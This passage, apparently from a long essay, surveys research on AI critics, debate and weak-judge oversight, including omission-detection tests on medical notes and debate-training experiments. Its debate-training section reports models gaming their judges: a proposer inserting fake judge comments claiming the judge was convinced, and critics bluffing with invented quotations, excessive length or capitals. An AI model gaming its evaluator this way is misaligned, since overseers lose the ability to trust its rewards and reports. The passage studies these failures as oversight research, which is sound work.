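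Buhl and colleagues suggest holding the proposer fixed and continuing to train the critic against it. If the proposer then starts to lose much more often, the critic had been missing something. They also suggest sampling many attempts from a trusted model and using the best of them to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. They say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees, and that the techniques available in 2025 were not good enough for a strong safety case. Both methods could also miss the same omission that the original training missed. For example, a model that has never connected a straight channel with flood peaks fifty kilometres away could produce a thousand objections to the river plan without mentioning the town.

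## Tests in which omissions were planted

Researchers can measure how often a critic notices an omission by deleting one fact from a complete text and asking the critic what is wrong. Because they know what they deleted, they can score the answer. The critics in these tests had no opponent to beat, so the tests measure what a critic notices and can put into words, and provide little evidence about how rewards for winning would change its behaviour.

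### Misleading summaries and planted bugs

In an early test of this kind at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and reveals at the end that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting calls it a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

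To test whether critiques like this help people, the researchers paid contractors to write summaries with a serious flaw that readers would have trouble spotting. They asked for a mixture of false statements and missing details. Other contractors then looked for faults, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Those working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time, each with a margin of about five points.

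Both percentages combine false statements and missing details, so they don't show how often the critiques exposed an omission. There is indirect evidence that the critiques helped with omissions, because complaints about missing content increased the most across all the summaries, including the honest ones. Most of the extra faults were minor, though. The help didn't make the contractors much less careful. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when the contractors had help and 73% when they did not.

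Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a flaw without saying what it is. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer and a person rated how serious the fault was. For summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models.

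This suggests that the model had information that its critiques left out, but the estimate may instead have relied on clues such as writing style, which are associated with flawed answers but don't reveal any particular flaw. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the estimate. Still, even an honest critic might give the river plan a low mark without being able to name the downstream town, and the council would learn only that something was wrong.

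OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained CriticGPT using people's ratings of critiques. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

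The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that lists more problems tends to catch more real bugs but also to report more false ones, and the researchers developed a search method that let them choose the balance between the two. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

A bug is usually in the code itself, so the critic can point to the faulty line. Researchers have to count omissions separately to learn how critics handle them.

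### Deleting one fact from a medical note

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. The usual safeguard is a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and flags problems. The industry calls this second model an "LLM judge", but it is a critic in the sense used here because its job is to find faults.

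Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether critics of this kind notice omissions. They sell evaluation tools and recommend their own method, which is a reason for caution. But they have released the test notes, the prompts and the critics' verdicts, so other people can check the main results.

The test needed complete notes, but doctors' own notes were incomplete. The researchers compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was about 11 in one collection and about 7 in the other. The researchers therefore repaired each note using a list of the facts its transcript established, which one model wrote and other models checked. To test the listing step, they ran it on consultations whose human authors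 had already written down the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650.

They could then delete one fact, such as a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. This was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the medical notes. For example, a doctor might record a finding under "examination" and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally.

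The researchers ended up with 293 notes with one omission each. Of these, 150 kept no trace of the omitted fact, 86 kept a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere. Another 202 notes had one added or altered statement. Every flawed note had a *clean twin*, the same note without the planted error.

### Eight critics and two scores

Fox and colleagues built eight critics by combining three choices. They told every critic to check that the transcript supported everything in the note, and told half of them to check also whether anything important was missing. Each critic gave either a yes-or-no answer or a mark from 0 to 10. They asked each critic either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

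The first of their two scores is *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the critic rates the flawed note below its clean twin, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5. One critic rated the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and tied in 63%, so it scored

0.27 + 0.63 / 2 ≈ 0.585.

This score overstates how well a critic would do in real use, where nobody has a complete version of the same note. The second score, which is closer to practice, compares how often the critic flags notes with an omission with how often it flags complete notes (false alarms).

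The eight critics had paired scores between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight were not instructed to look for missing facts, so their low scores are unsurprising. But the four that were instructed to do so still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. On single notes, the critic with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

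The same critic also scored high on false statements outside this test, with 0.83 on errors that independent physicians had labelled. No comparable set of labelled omissions exists, so its lower scores on omissions depend on the researchers' own view of what a note should contain. A short note can leave out part of a conversation and still be good.

The gap also appeared when the critic was another company's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the eight designs scored about 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered statements, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better of the two was useful on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and 2% of the complete ones. A critic's performance on single notes therefore depends partly on the model.

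DeLucia and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support from a study of critics that check whether medical chatbots' answers are complete. Fox and colleagues report that those critics performed at or slightly above chance, and that changing their prompts mostly changed how readily they objected.

### Why asking differently didn't help

Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" gives a language model nothing to check. If a note wrongly states that the patient has no allergies, a critic can compare that sentence with the transcript, but if the note leaves the allergy out, every sentence in it may be correct.

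Rewording the question made the critic flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. When the researchers told the simplest yes-or-no critic to look for missing information too, it flagged 40% of the notes with omissions instead of 10%, but also 32% of the complete notes instead of 9%.

The most sensitive of the eight critics flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions and 32.1% of complete ones. If 300 of 1,000 notes had omissions, it would flag about 127 of them, along with about 225 complete notes. A flag would therefore raise the chance that a note has an omission only from 30% to 36%.

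One change to a critic's instructions worked somewhat better. The critic, which the researchers' company uses in its own product, had been told that omissions were not errors. When that line was deleted, the share of omissions it caught fell from 16% to 13%. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share to 26%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12%. That false-alarm rate is still above the 10% that the researchers treat as the most a working system could tolerate.

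Asking the critic eight times and combining its answers raised the paired score on omissions by less than 0.04 on average. Repetition cancels out random errors, but it can't help much when the critic misses the same fact every time.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In one search, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. The apparent gain was probably luck, since picking the best of many prompts on a small test tends to favor one that happened to do well on that test.

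GEPA also had a handicap that can't be seen in its scores. To keep costs low, the researchers had made the critics answer without reasoning first. In an early search, the winning prompt told the critic to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which is hard to do without reasoning step by step. When the researchers later gave the critic the same prompt and a large allowance for reasoning, it caught more omissions at an acceptable false-alarm rate than any other method in the study.

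### Listing the facts before checking them

That prompt and a procedure the researchers designed by hand both replace the open question with many narrow ones. The hand-designed procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the important facts. There are about 39.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by importance.
3. The critic looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it present, partly present or absent.
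4. The procedure flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The critic now has to answer questions such as "Does this note record the clindamycin allergy?", which it can do by searching the note, instead of guessing what might be missing.

The last step is important because one missing fact barely changes an average. By the critic's count, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%. In a test on 47 consultations, a cut-off based on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same 2.1% false alarm rate. A council that scored river plans by the share of topics they covered would have the same problem, because a plan that covered 37 of 38 topics would look almost complete even if the missing topic was the town.

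On the full set, the four-step procedure caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms. The single long prompt, with room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms.

| Critic | Paired score, added or altered statements | Paired score, omissions | Omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
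| Also checks for missing facts, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Also checks for missing facts, 0–10 mark, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step procedure | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note and catches more omissions, including 59% of those graded critical, against 40% for the four-step procedure. But it flags a note only by giving it a score below 10, so a doctor has to reread the whole note to find the problem. The four-step procedure names the missing fact. It is weak at detecting false statements, because an invented sentence doesn't remove anything from the list, so it needs a second critic to look for those.

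Two further experiments help show where the improvement comes from. Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary critic the list of facts but still asked it for one overall mark. Its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the procedure, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.79. Having the list therefore accounts for less than a third of the gain, and judging the facts one by one accounts for the rest. Extra reasoning raised the ordinary critic's score to 0.67 without the list and 0.70 with it.

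If 300 of 1,000 notes had omissions, the four-step procedure would correctly flag about 74 of them and wrongly flag about 19 complete notes, so a flag raises the chance of an omission from 30% to 80%. It would pass the other 226 notes with omissions along with 681 complete ones, so a note it passes still has a 25% chance of missing something. For the single prompt, the chance of an omission is 72% after a flag and 22% after a pass. A doctor therefore has good reason to take a flag from either critic seriously, but learns little when a critic passes a note.

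### How far to trust the improvement

The four-step procedure resembles the way the researchers built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. They partly address this with a cruder critic that also lists facts, but uses different prompts and a different model to make the list. Its paired score on omissions was about as good. They also showed a doctor ten notes on which the procedure and the best of the eight critics disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The doctor agreed with the procedure on all ten, but was one of the study's authors.

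Both methods had more difficulty with real notes. The researchers ran them on 261 notes from commercial products, including 87 in which an earlier review had confirmed an omission. The four-step procedure flagged 22% of the notes that the review had passed, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of these flags may point to real omissions that the review missed, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. With its threshold reset for these notes, the single prompt caught 32% of the omissions with 5% false alarms. Anyone using such a critic would have to recalibrate it on their own documents, including some already known to be complete.

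Both methods nearly always missed the omission when the note fully restated the fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes, the procedure flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions still matter because the remaining mention was almost always under a different heading, so a reader who went to the expected section wouldn't find the fact.

A river plan can have the same defect. Suppose a table in an appendix gives a rise of 40 centimetres at the lowest gauge, but the risks chapter never mentions the town. A critic that asks whether the plan reports the rise will find that it does, even though most councillors will read only the risks chapter.

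### Why a gap is hard to see

A simpler test suggests why language models have this trouble. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. A short program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions line by line.

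The researchers graded each model with an *F1 score*, which is high only if the model names most of the missing lines and few others. The best model averaged 71% across the three kinds of document. For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5%. On missing lines of poetry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%.

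Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of *attention*, the mechanism they use to process text. Attention works by weighing the pieces of text a model is given, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh, unlike an inserted line about Harry Potter. To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line. On poems, Claude's score rose to 87.4%, Llama's to 60.7% and GPT-4.1-mini's to 50.4%.

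The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker shows where to look, which would help almost any reader, including one without an attention mechanism. The models might also be bad at long comparisons. A critic can't use this remedy on a real document, because anyone who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission.

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do when given two versions side by side. The medical study is better evidence that the difficulty persists, because its critics included a 2026 model and had to compare meanings instead of matching lines. Giving its critics more time to reason improved their scores on both omissions and false statements, so the gap between the two didn't close.

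Fu and colleagues also noticed that models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. They suspect that a model can recite a long missing stretch in one go, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If so, the single missing paragraph in a river plan is one of the harder cases.

People may not have the same bias. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of either kind. The physicians also had a different task and no source document to compare with the messages, and Fox and colleagues didn't test any human reviewers. The comparison is a hint that the gap is specific to language models rather than common to all reviewers, but nobody has yet given people and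 models the same notes.

### A plan has no transcript

The four-step procedure starts from a transcript, which contains every fact the note should record. A plan has no equivalent, because its consequences haven't happened yet and nobody has a complete list of them, so the critic has to write the list. Chen and colleagues (2026), in work that Fox and colleagues cite, found a similar limit in a different kind of review, where a reviewer could question only the possibilities it could name.

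A critic of the river plan could still follow the four steps. It would start with a map, the gauge records and a drawing of the new channel, but not the plan's text, just as the first model in the medical procedure doesn't see the note. From the map, it can follow the water downhill and ask about each place it reaches, whereas a critic that has just read the plan's chapters on cost, farmland and dry streets may mostly raise more effects of those same kinds.

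Suppose the critic writes 40 questions, including what happens to flood peaks at the town, groundwater beside the channel, gravel in the lower river, and a ferry crossing. It grades the question about flood peaks as critical and the one about the ferry as minor, then checks whether the plan answers each question. The plan gives no figure for the flood peak at the town, so the critic easily finds the omission, flags the plan, and names the gap.

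This flag is weaker evidence of an omission than the flag on a medical note. The transcript proves that the patient mentioned an allergy, so a note without it has left something out, whereas the critic lists only possible effects. If the channel makes no difference to the town, the plan has left out nothing important. Someone still has to calculate how much sooner the flood wave will arrive and how high it will rise.

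A longer list won't solve the problem by itself. The cruder critic in the medical study listed about 62 facts for each consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them all, including 98.7% of the complete notes. A standard list of 200 possible consequences would likewise flag nearly all complete river plans, and the council would soon stop reading the flags. The council can keep the number of flags manageable by requiring the proposer to answer only the questions graded critical.

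If the critic flags only what is on its list, the chance that it flags the missing flood peaks is

chance that they are on the list × chance that it flags them if they are.

In the medical study the first factor was close to 1, judging by the 646 of 650 facts recovered, yet the procedure caught only 40% of the critical omissions. Suppose the river critic writes a question about the town's flood peaks 60% of the time and, when it does, catches the omission 40% of the time, as the medical procedure did. It will then flag the gap 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. The second factor may well be higher for plans, because a whole missing subject is easier to notice than one missing line. But even if the critic never fails at that step, it will flag the gap only 60% of the time, because it won't have written the question in the other 40% of cases.

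A critic can draw some of its questions from records of earlier projects. A critic given the history of the Upper Rhine can put flood crests, the depth of the bed and groundwater on its list for the next river. This works only for plans that resemble something people have done before, and it doesn't ensure correct answers. Honsell would have had falling water levels on his list but would have answered that question wrongly.

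The critic can also collect questions from other people, such as the engineers of a neighbouring city or the residents of the lower valley. Their lists help to the extent that they include things the critic's own list lacks. A critic that is a copy of the proposer may write a list with the same gaps as the plan.

The planted tests don't measure how often a critic would think of a consequence that no document mentions. A researcher has to know a fact to delete it, and the transcript gave the critic the same knowledge. The detection rates of 24.6% and 36.9% therefore measure only how often a critic noticed the absence of something it could have read about a moment before.

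A better test for plans would use finished projects. Researchers could give a critic the original plan and the information available at the time, ask it to list possible consequences, and compare the list with what happened. Gallop did something like this with teams of engineers and the torpedo plan. To test a language model, researchers would need projects missing from its training data. A model asked in 2026 about straightening the Upper Rhine could list the floods that followed from its training data, even if it couldn't predict floods on another river.

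## Critics before weaker AI judges

The first debates that clearly helped a judge were about stories the judge hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people read a short story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. Judges who saw only the arguments and some quotations chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, the usual comparison, where a single party argues, unopposed, for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton,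 Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks tested. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics problems, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

An omission in a plan is closer to the hidden story, because the judge lacks a fact that the critic may have. If the critic can produce gauge readings from the downstream town, the two sides have a document to argue about, as they did in these experiments. But the debaters used software that confirmed their quotations, and Khan and colleagues warn that without it a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is right. Many side effects also aren't recorded in any document a critic could quote. If the critic works out the town's flood peaks from a map and the length of the channel, the judge has to follow the critic's reasoning, and debate helped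 less in that case. It therefore matters whether a critic can help a judge who has the facts but can't put them together.

### A critic that may agree

Most of these experiments required a debater or consultant to defend a wrong answer, which makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. When they let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge accepted its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. With an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

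*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also lets the critic choose its position. A model solved each problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then read the solution and either agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem and the whole solution, judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In the comparison condition, the first model argued for its solution with no critic.

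As with a sincere dissenter, this critic's disagreement is already some evidence of a flaw.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge recognises right solutions and wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it recognises none of the wrong ones. The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own working when it reached a correct verdict.

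| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own working, no critic | Judge did its own working, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
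| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three pairings, while the changes in the last two are small enough to be due to chance. The first gain is given as a range because it depended on the judge's instructions. The judge performed better on its own when its instructions were simpler, so it had less to gain from a critic.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Hearing from a proposer alone had made the judges more likely to approve any solution, right or wrong. A city that hears only from the engineers who designed the channel should allow for the same effect.

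### What the judge needs from the critic

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

To be useful, the critic has to be more accurate than the judge, at least if the judge learns only whether the critic agrees. Suppose each would assess 70% of river plans correctly on its own, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the judge has no reason to change its mind. Now suppose the critic assesses 85% of plans correctly. Out of 1,000 plans, only the critic will be right on about 255, and only the judge on about 105. The judge should therefore side with the critic when they disagree, and will then be right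 85% of the time.

The successful judges relied heavily on the critic and scored within three points of it. They therefore also repeated its mistakes, most of which were failures to object to a wrong solution. If the critic of a river plan overlooks the town, a judge that relies on it this heavily will approve the channel.

A common argument for AI critics is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This was true of every debater in the study. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but scored 76% to 91% when checking solutions. The critic still didn't help in two pairings, because the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic.

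Those two judges also did less of their own working once a critic had spoken. Suppose the critic tells the city that a flood wave will reach the town in 23 hours instead of 64. One judge measures the new channel, looks up the speed of the water and checks whether the figure is about right. Another only summarises what was said, writing that the critic has concerns about timing, the proposer is confident in the design, and the plan seems sound on balance.

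Any judge can confirm that the plan never mentions the town, but a judge who can't follow the flood calculation can only decide whom to believe about it.

The study has too few pairings to settle how much each condition matters. Both conditions held or both failed in every pairing, so the results can't show whether one would be enough without the other. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, adds a set of mathematics problems and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That reading fits the same five results, but the minimum can't be a fixed share of problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles and benefited from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming tasks and did not.

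### Replies and the judge's own questions

Elasky and colleagues also tried leaving out the rebuttals, showing the judge only the solution and the opening statements. In the successful pairings, this made no measurable difference to the scores, and the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes much less computation than a full debate.

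That result probably depends on judges who can check an objection for themselves. In the debate over whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali, a traveller who heard the passport objection but not the reply would have needlessly given up Bali.

Letting the judge ask questions has made little difference either. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges could comment after each round and question either debater. They were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished debate. The researchers found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions with one model, found no significant effect and left the questions out of their main experiments.

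A consultant with something to hide can usually keep it hidden, even though questions should matter most in consultancy, where they are the judge's only defence. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judges' most common error was failing to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

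In the mock trials, judge-led questioning beat the advocates only when Mr. Right had no clue to the hidden fact. In all the AI debates, both debaters had read the whole story, so these experiments can't show whether a judge's questions would help when the critic knows as little as the judge.

Even a well-informed critic may fail to use what it knows. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debater arguing for the right answer missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases that the judge got wrong. In 33% of those cases, the judge ended the session too early, sometimes immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning.

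### Training both sides before a fixed judge

The AI debaters described so far had instructions but no training in debate. The original proposal was to train them, which makes the judge's task much harder because training reinforces whatever wins, whether that is being right or *judge hacking* (exploiting the judge's errors). Early signs were good. When Khan and colleagues had their debaters write several arguments and submit the most persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that actual training also made judges more accurate, again when they lacked the text.

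In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model to debate mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for both roles. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides the reward.) Each round had four steps:

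1. As the proposer, the model solves a problem and shows its solution.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight separate times whether the proposer's final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

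Training then adjusted the model to get more reward in each role. The judge was not trained, so it never learned from its mistakes. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model it judged could solve slightly fewer at the start but soon overtook it.

The researchers knew the true answers and used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one proposer that faced the judge without a critic and another whose reward came directly from the true answers. On problems kept out of training, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the true answers. The critic thus recovered about 45% of the difference between the other two:

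(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

### Why stability matters more than two points

The two-point gain is small. The researchers calculate a probability of more than 99% that it is real, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

After the peak, without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to write fake comments from the judge or the critic, such as one announcing that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

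Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when the verdicts have no connection with the truth. If *a* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it accepts, *c* the right answers it rejects and *d* the wrong answers it rejects, then

coefficient = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)].

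Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A careful judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.69. After the proposer has learned some tricks, the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, and the coefficient falls to 0.20. But the proposer's reward, the share of answers accepted, has risen from 69% to 96%, so anyone who looked only at the reward would think training was going very well.

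With a critic, the judge's coefficient held up for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Comparing peaks favors the proposer without a critic, because the researchers needed the true answers to identify its peak. A city that trains a system to write river plans has no answer key and would probably keep training as long as the judge's approval rose. It might well end up with a system far past its peak.

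The researchers say they don't fully understand why the critic had this effect. Late in training, the critic mostly pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims or complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. The judge still worked through the solution and the critique step by step.

In some runs, the critic was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. The reward was constant-sum, so a critic that confirmed a correct solution lost the point to the proposer, and this incentive outweighed the instructions. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

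### Winning by length

In early runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Many of those wins must have been against correct solutions. A proposer also learns little from losing if it loses whatever it writes.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated again. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players.

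They also concede that a limit this short can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. This is often tolerable in mathematics, where pointing out one wrong step may be enough for the judge. The critic is told to find the "single, outcome-changing error" and ignore minor issues.

A river plan might leave out ten side effects. If a councillor needs 50 words to understand each one, a 150-word critique has room for three. The critic will pick the three that seem most likely to win, which may not be the most harmful. If damage to farmers' groundwater is worse than flooding but takes 200 words to explain, the council may never hear of it. A critic whose first objection is enough to win has no reason to add a second. And if all ten effects together would justify rejecting the plan but none would alone, the critic has no single decisive error to report.

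The city could send the plan back after each successful critique and hold another round. At three side effects a round, the critic would expose all ten in four rounds if it knew of them and kept winning. Alternatively, the city could allow 150 words for each objection and have the judge rule on each one separately. A critic could then try to win by making more objections instead of longer ones, so each failed objection would have to count against it. These experiments tested neither arrangement.

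### Bluffs and false alarms

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing. Often writing in capitals, it made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Software like that in Khan and colleagues' debates would have flagged the made-up quotations, but not a false claim about what the question meant.

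The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with both a critique and a reply from the proposer, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable without either. With the reply, the proposer ended up nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic before the normal judge. A reply had made no difference before the normal judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. Replies therefore seem most useful when the judge, like many city councillors, can't check an objection unaided.

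In another test, the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training didn't correct the critic's behavior, because the judge kept believing the errors it invented. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the proposer's solutions improved about as much as before.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also saw their proposer become more accurate at mathematics while their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Wells's team used easier problems, most of which its model could solve before training, and limited how long the model could think. Those differences may help explain why judge hacking got worse in that experiment but less severe in Google DeepMind's.

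A proposer can improve under an unfair judge as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones. Suppose a critic's false alarms cause the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. A right answer then wins 30% of the time and a wrong one 5%, so training still favours right answers. But a city that used the same critic to review finished plans would turn down most of the good ones. Good results from training with a critic therefore don't guarantee that the critic's objections are true.

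A critic may also know the truth but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained critics separately, using the true answers. The critics learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic for the critics to learn from or too hard to change.

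Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training more cheaply. For each of 28 problems drawn from programming, formal proofs and puzzles, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge scored them, and the researchers studied what happens when each side submits the best-scoring of several attempts.

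Applying this selection to the proposer alone raised the judge's approval on the programming problems but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic made this effect less severe on both the programming problems and the proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones did not measurably change the proposer's accuracy. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

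Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right. Picking the best of ten attempts puts much less pressure on the proposer than a full training run does, so the proposer may never have learned to beat Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic. The group also says that its method can't detect small benefits.

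Arcadia Alignment had turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money, which revealed another problem with false alarms. The critic would report a flaw, retract it, report another, and sometimes reach a real flaw only after several mistakes. By then the judge was very suspicious. If a critique lists four false flaws and one real one, and the judge has time to check two at random, it has a 40% chance of checking the real one. If the judge reads in order and stops at the first mistake, it never reaches a real flaw at the end of the list. A critic that suspects the channel will harm the town should therefore do the calculation before reporting the harm.

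### People and AI systems as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on claims about ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about. Five experiments included 507 people in total. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

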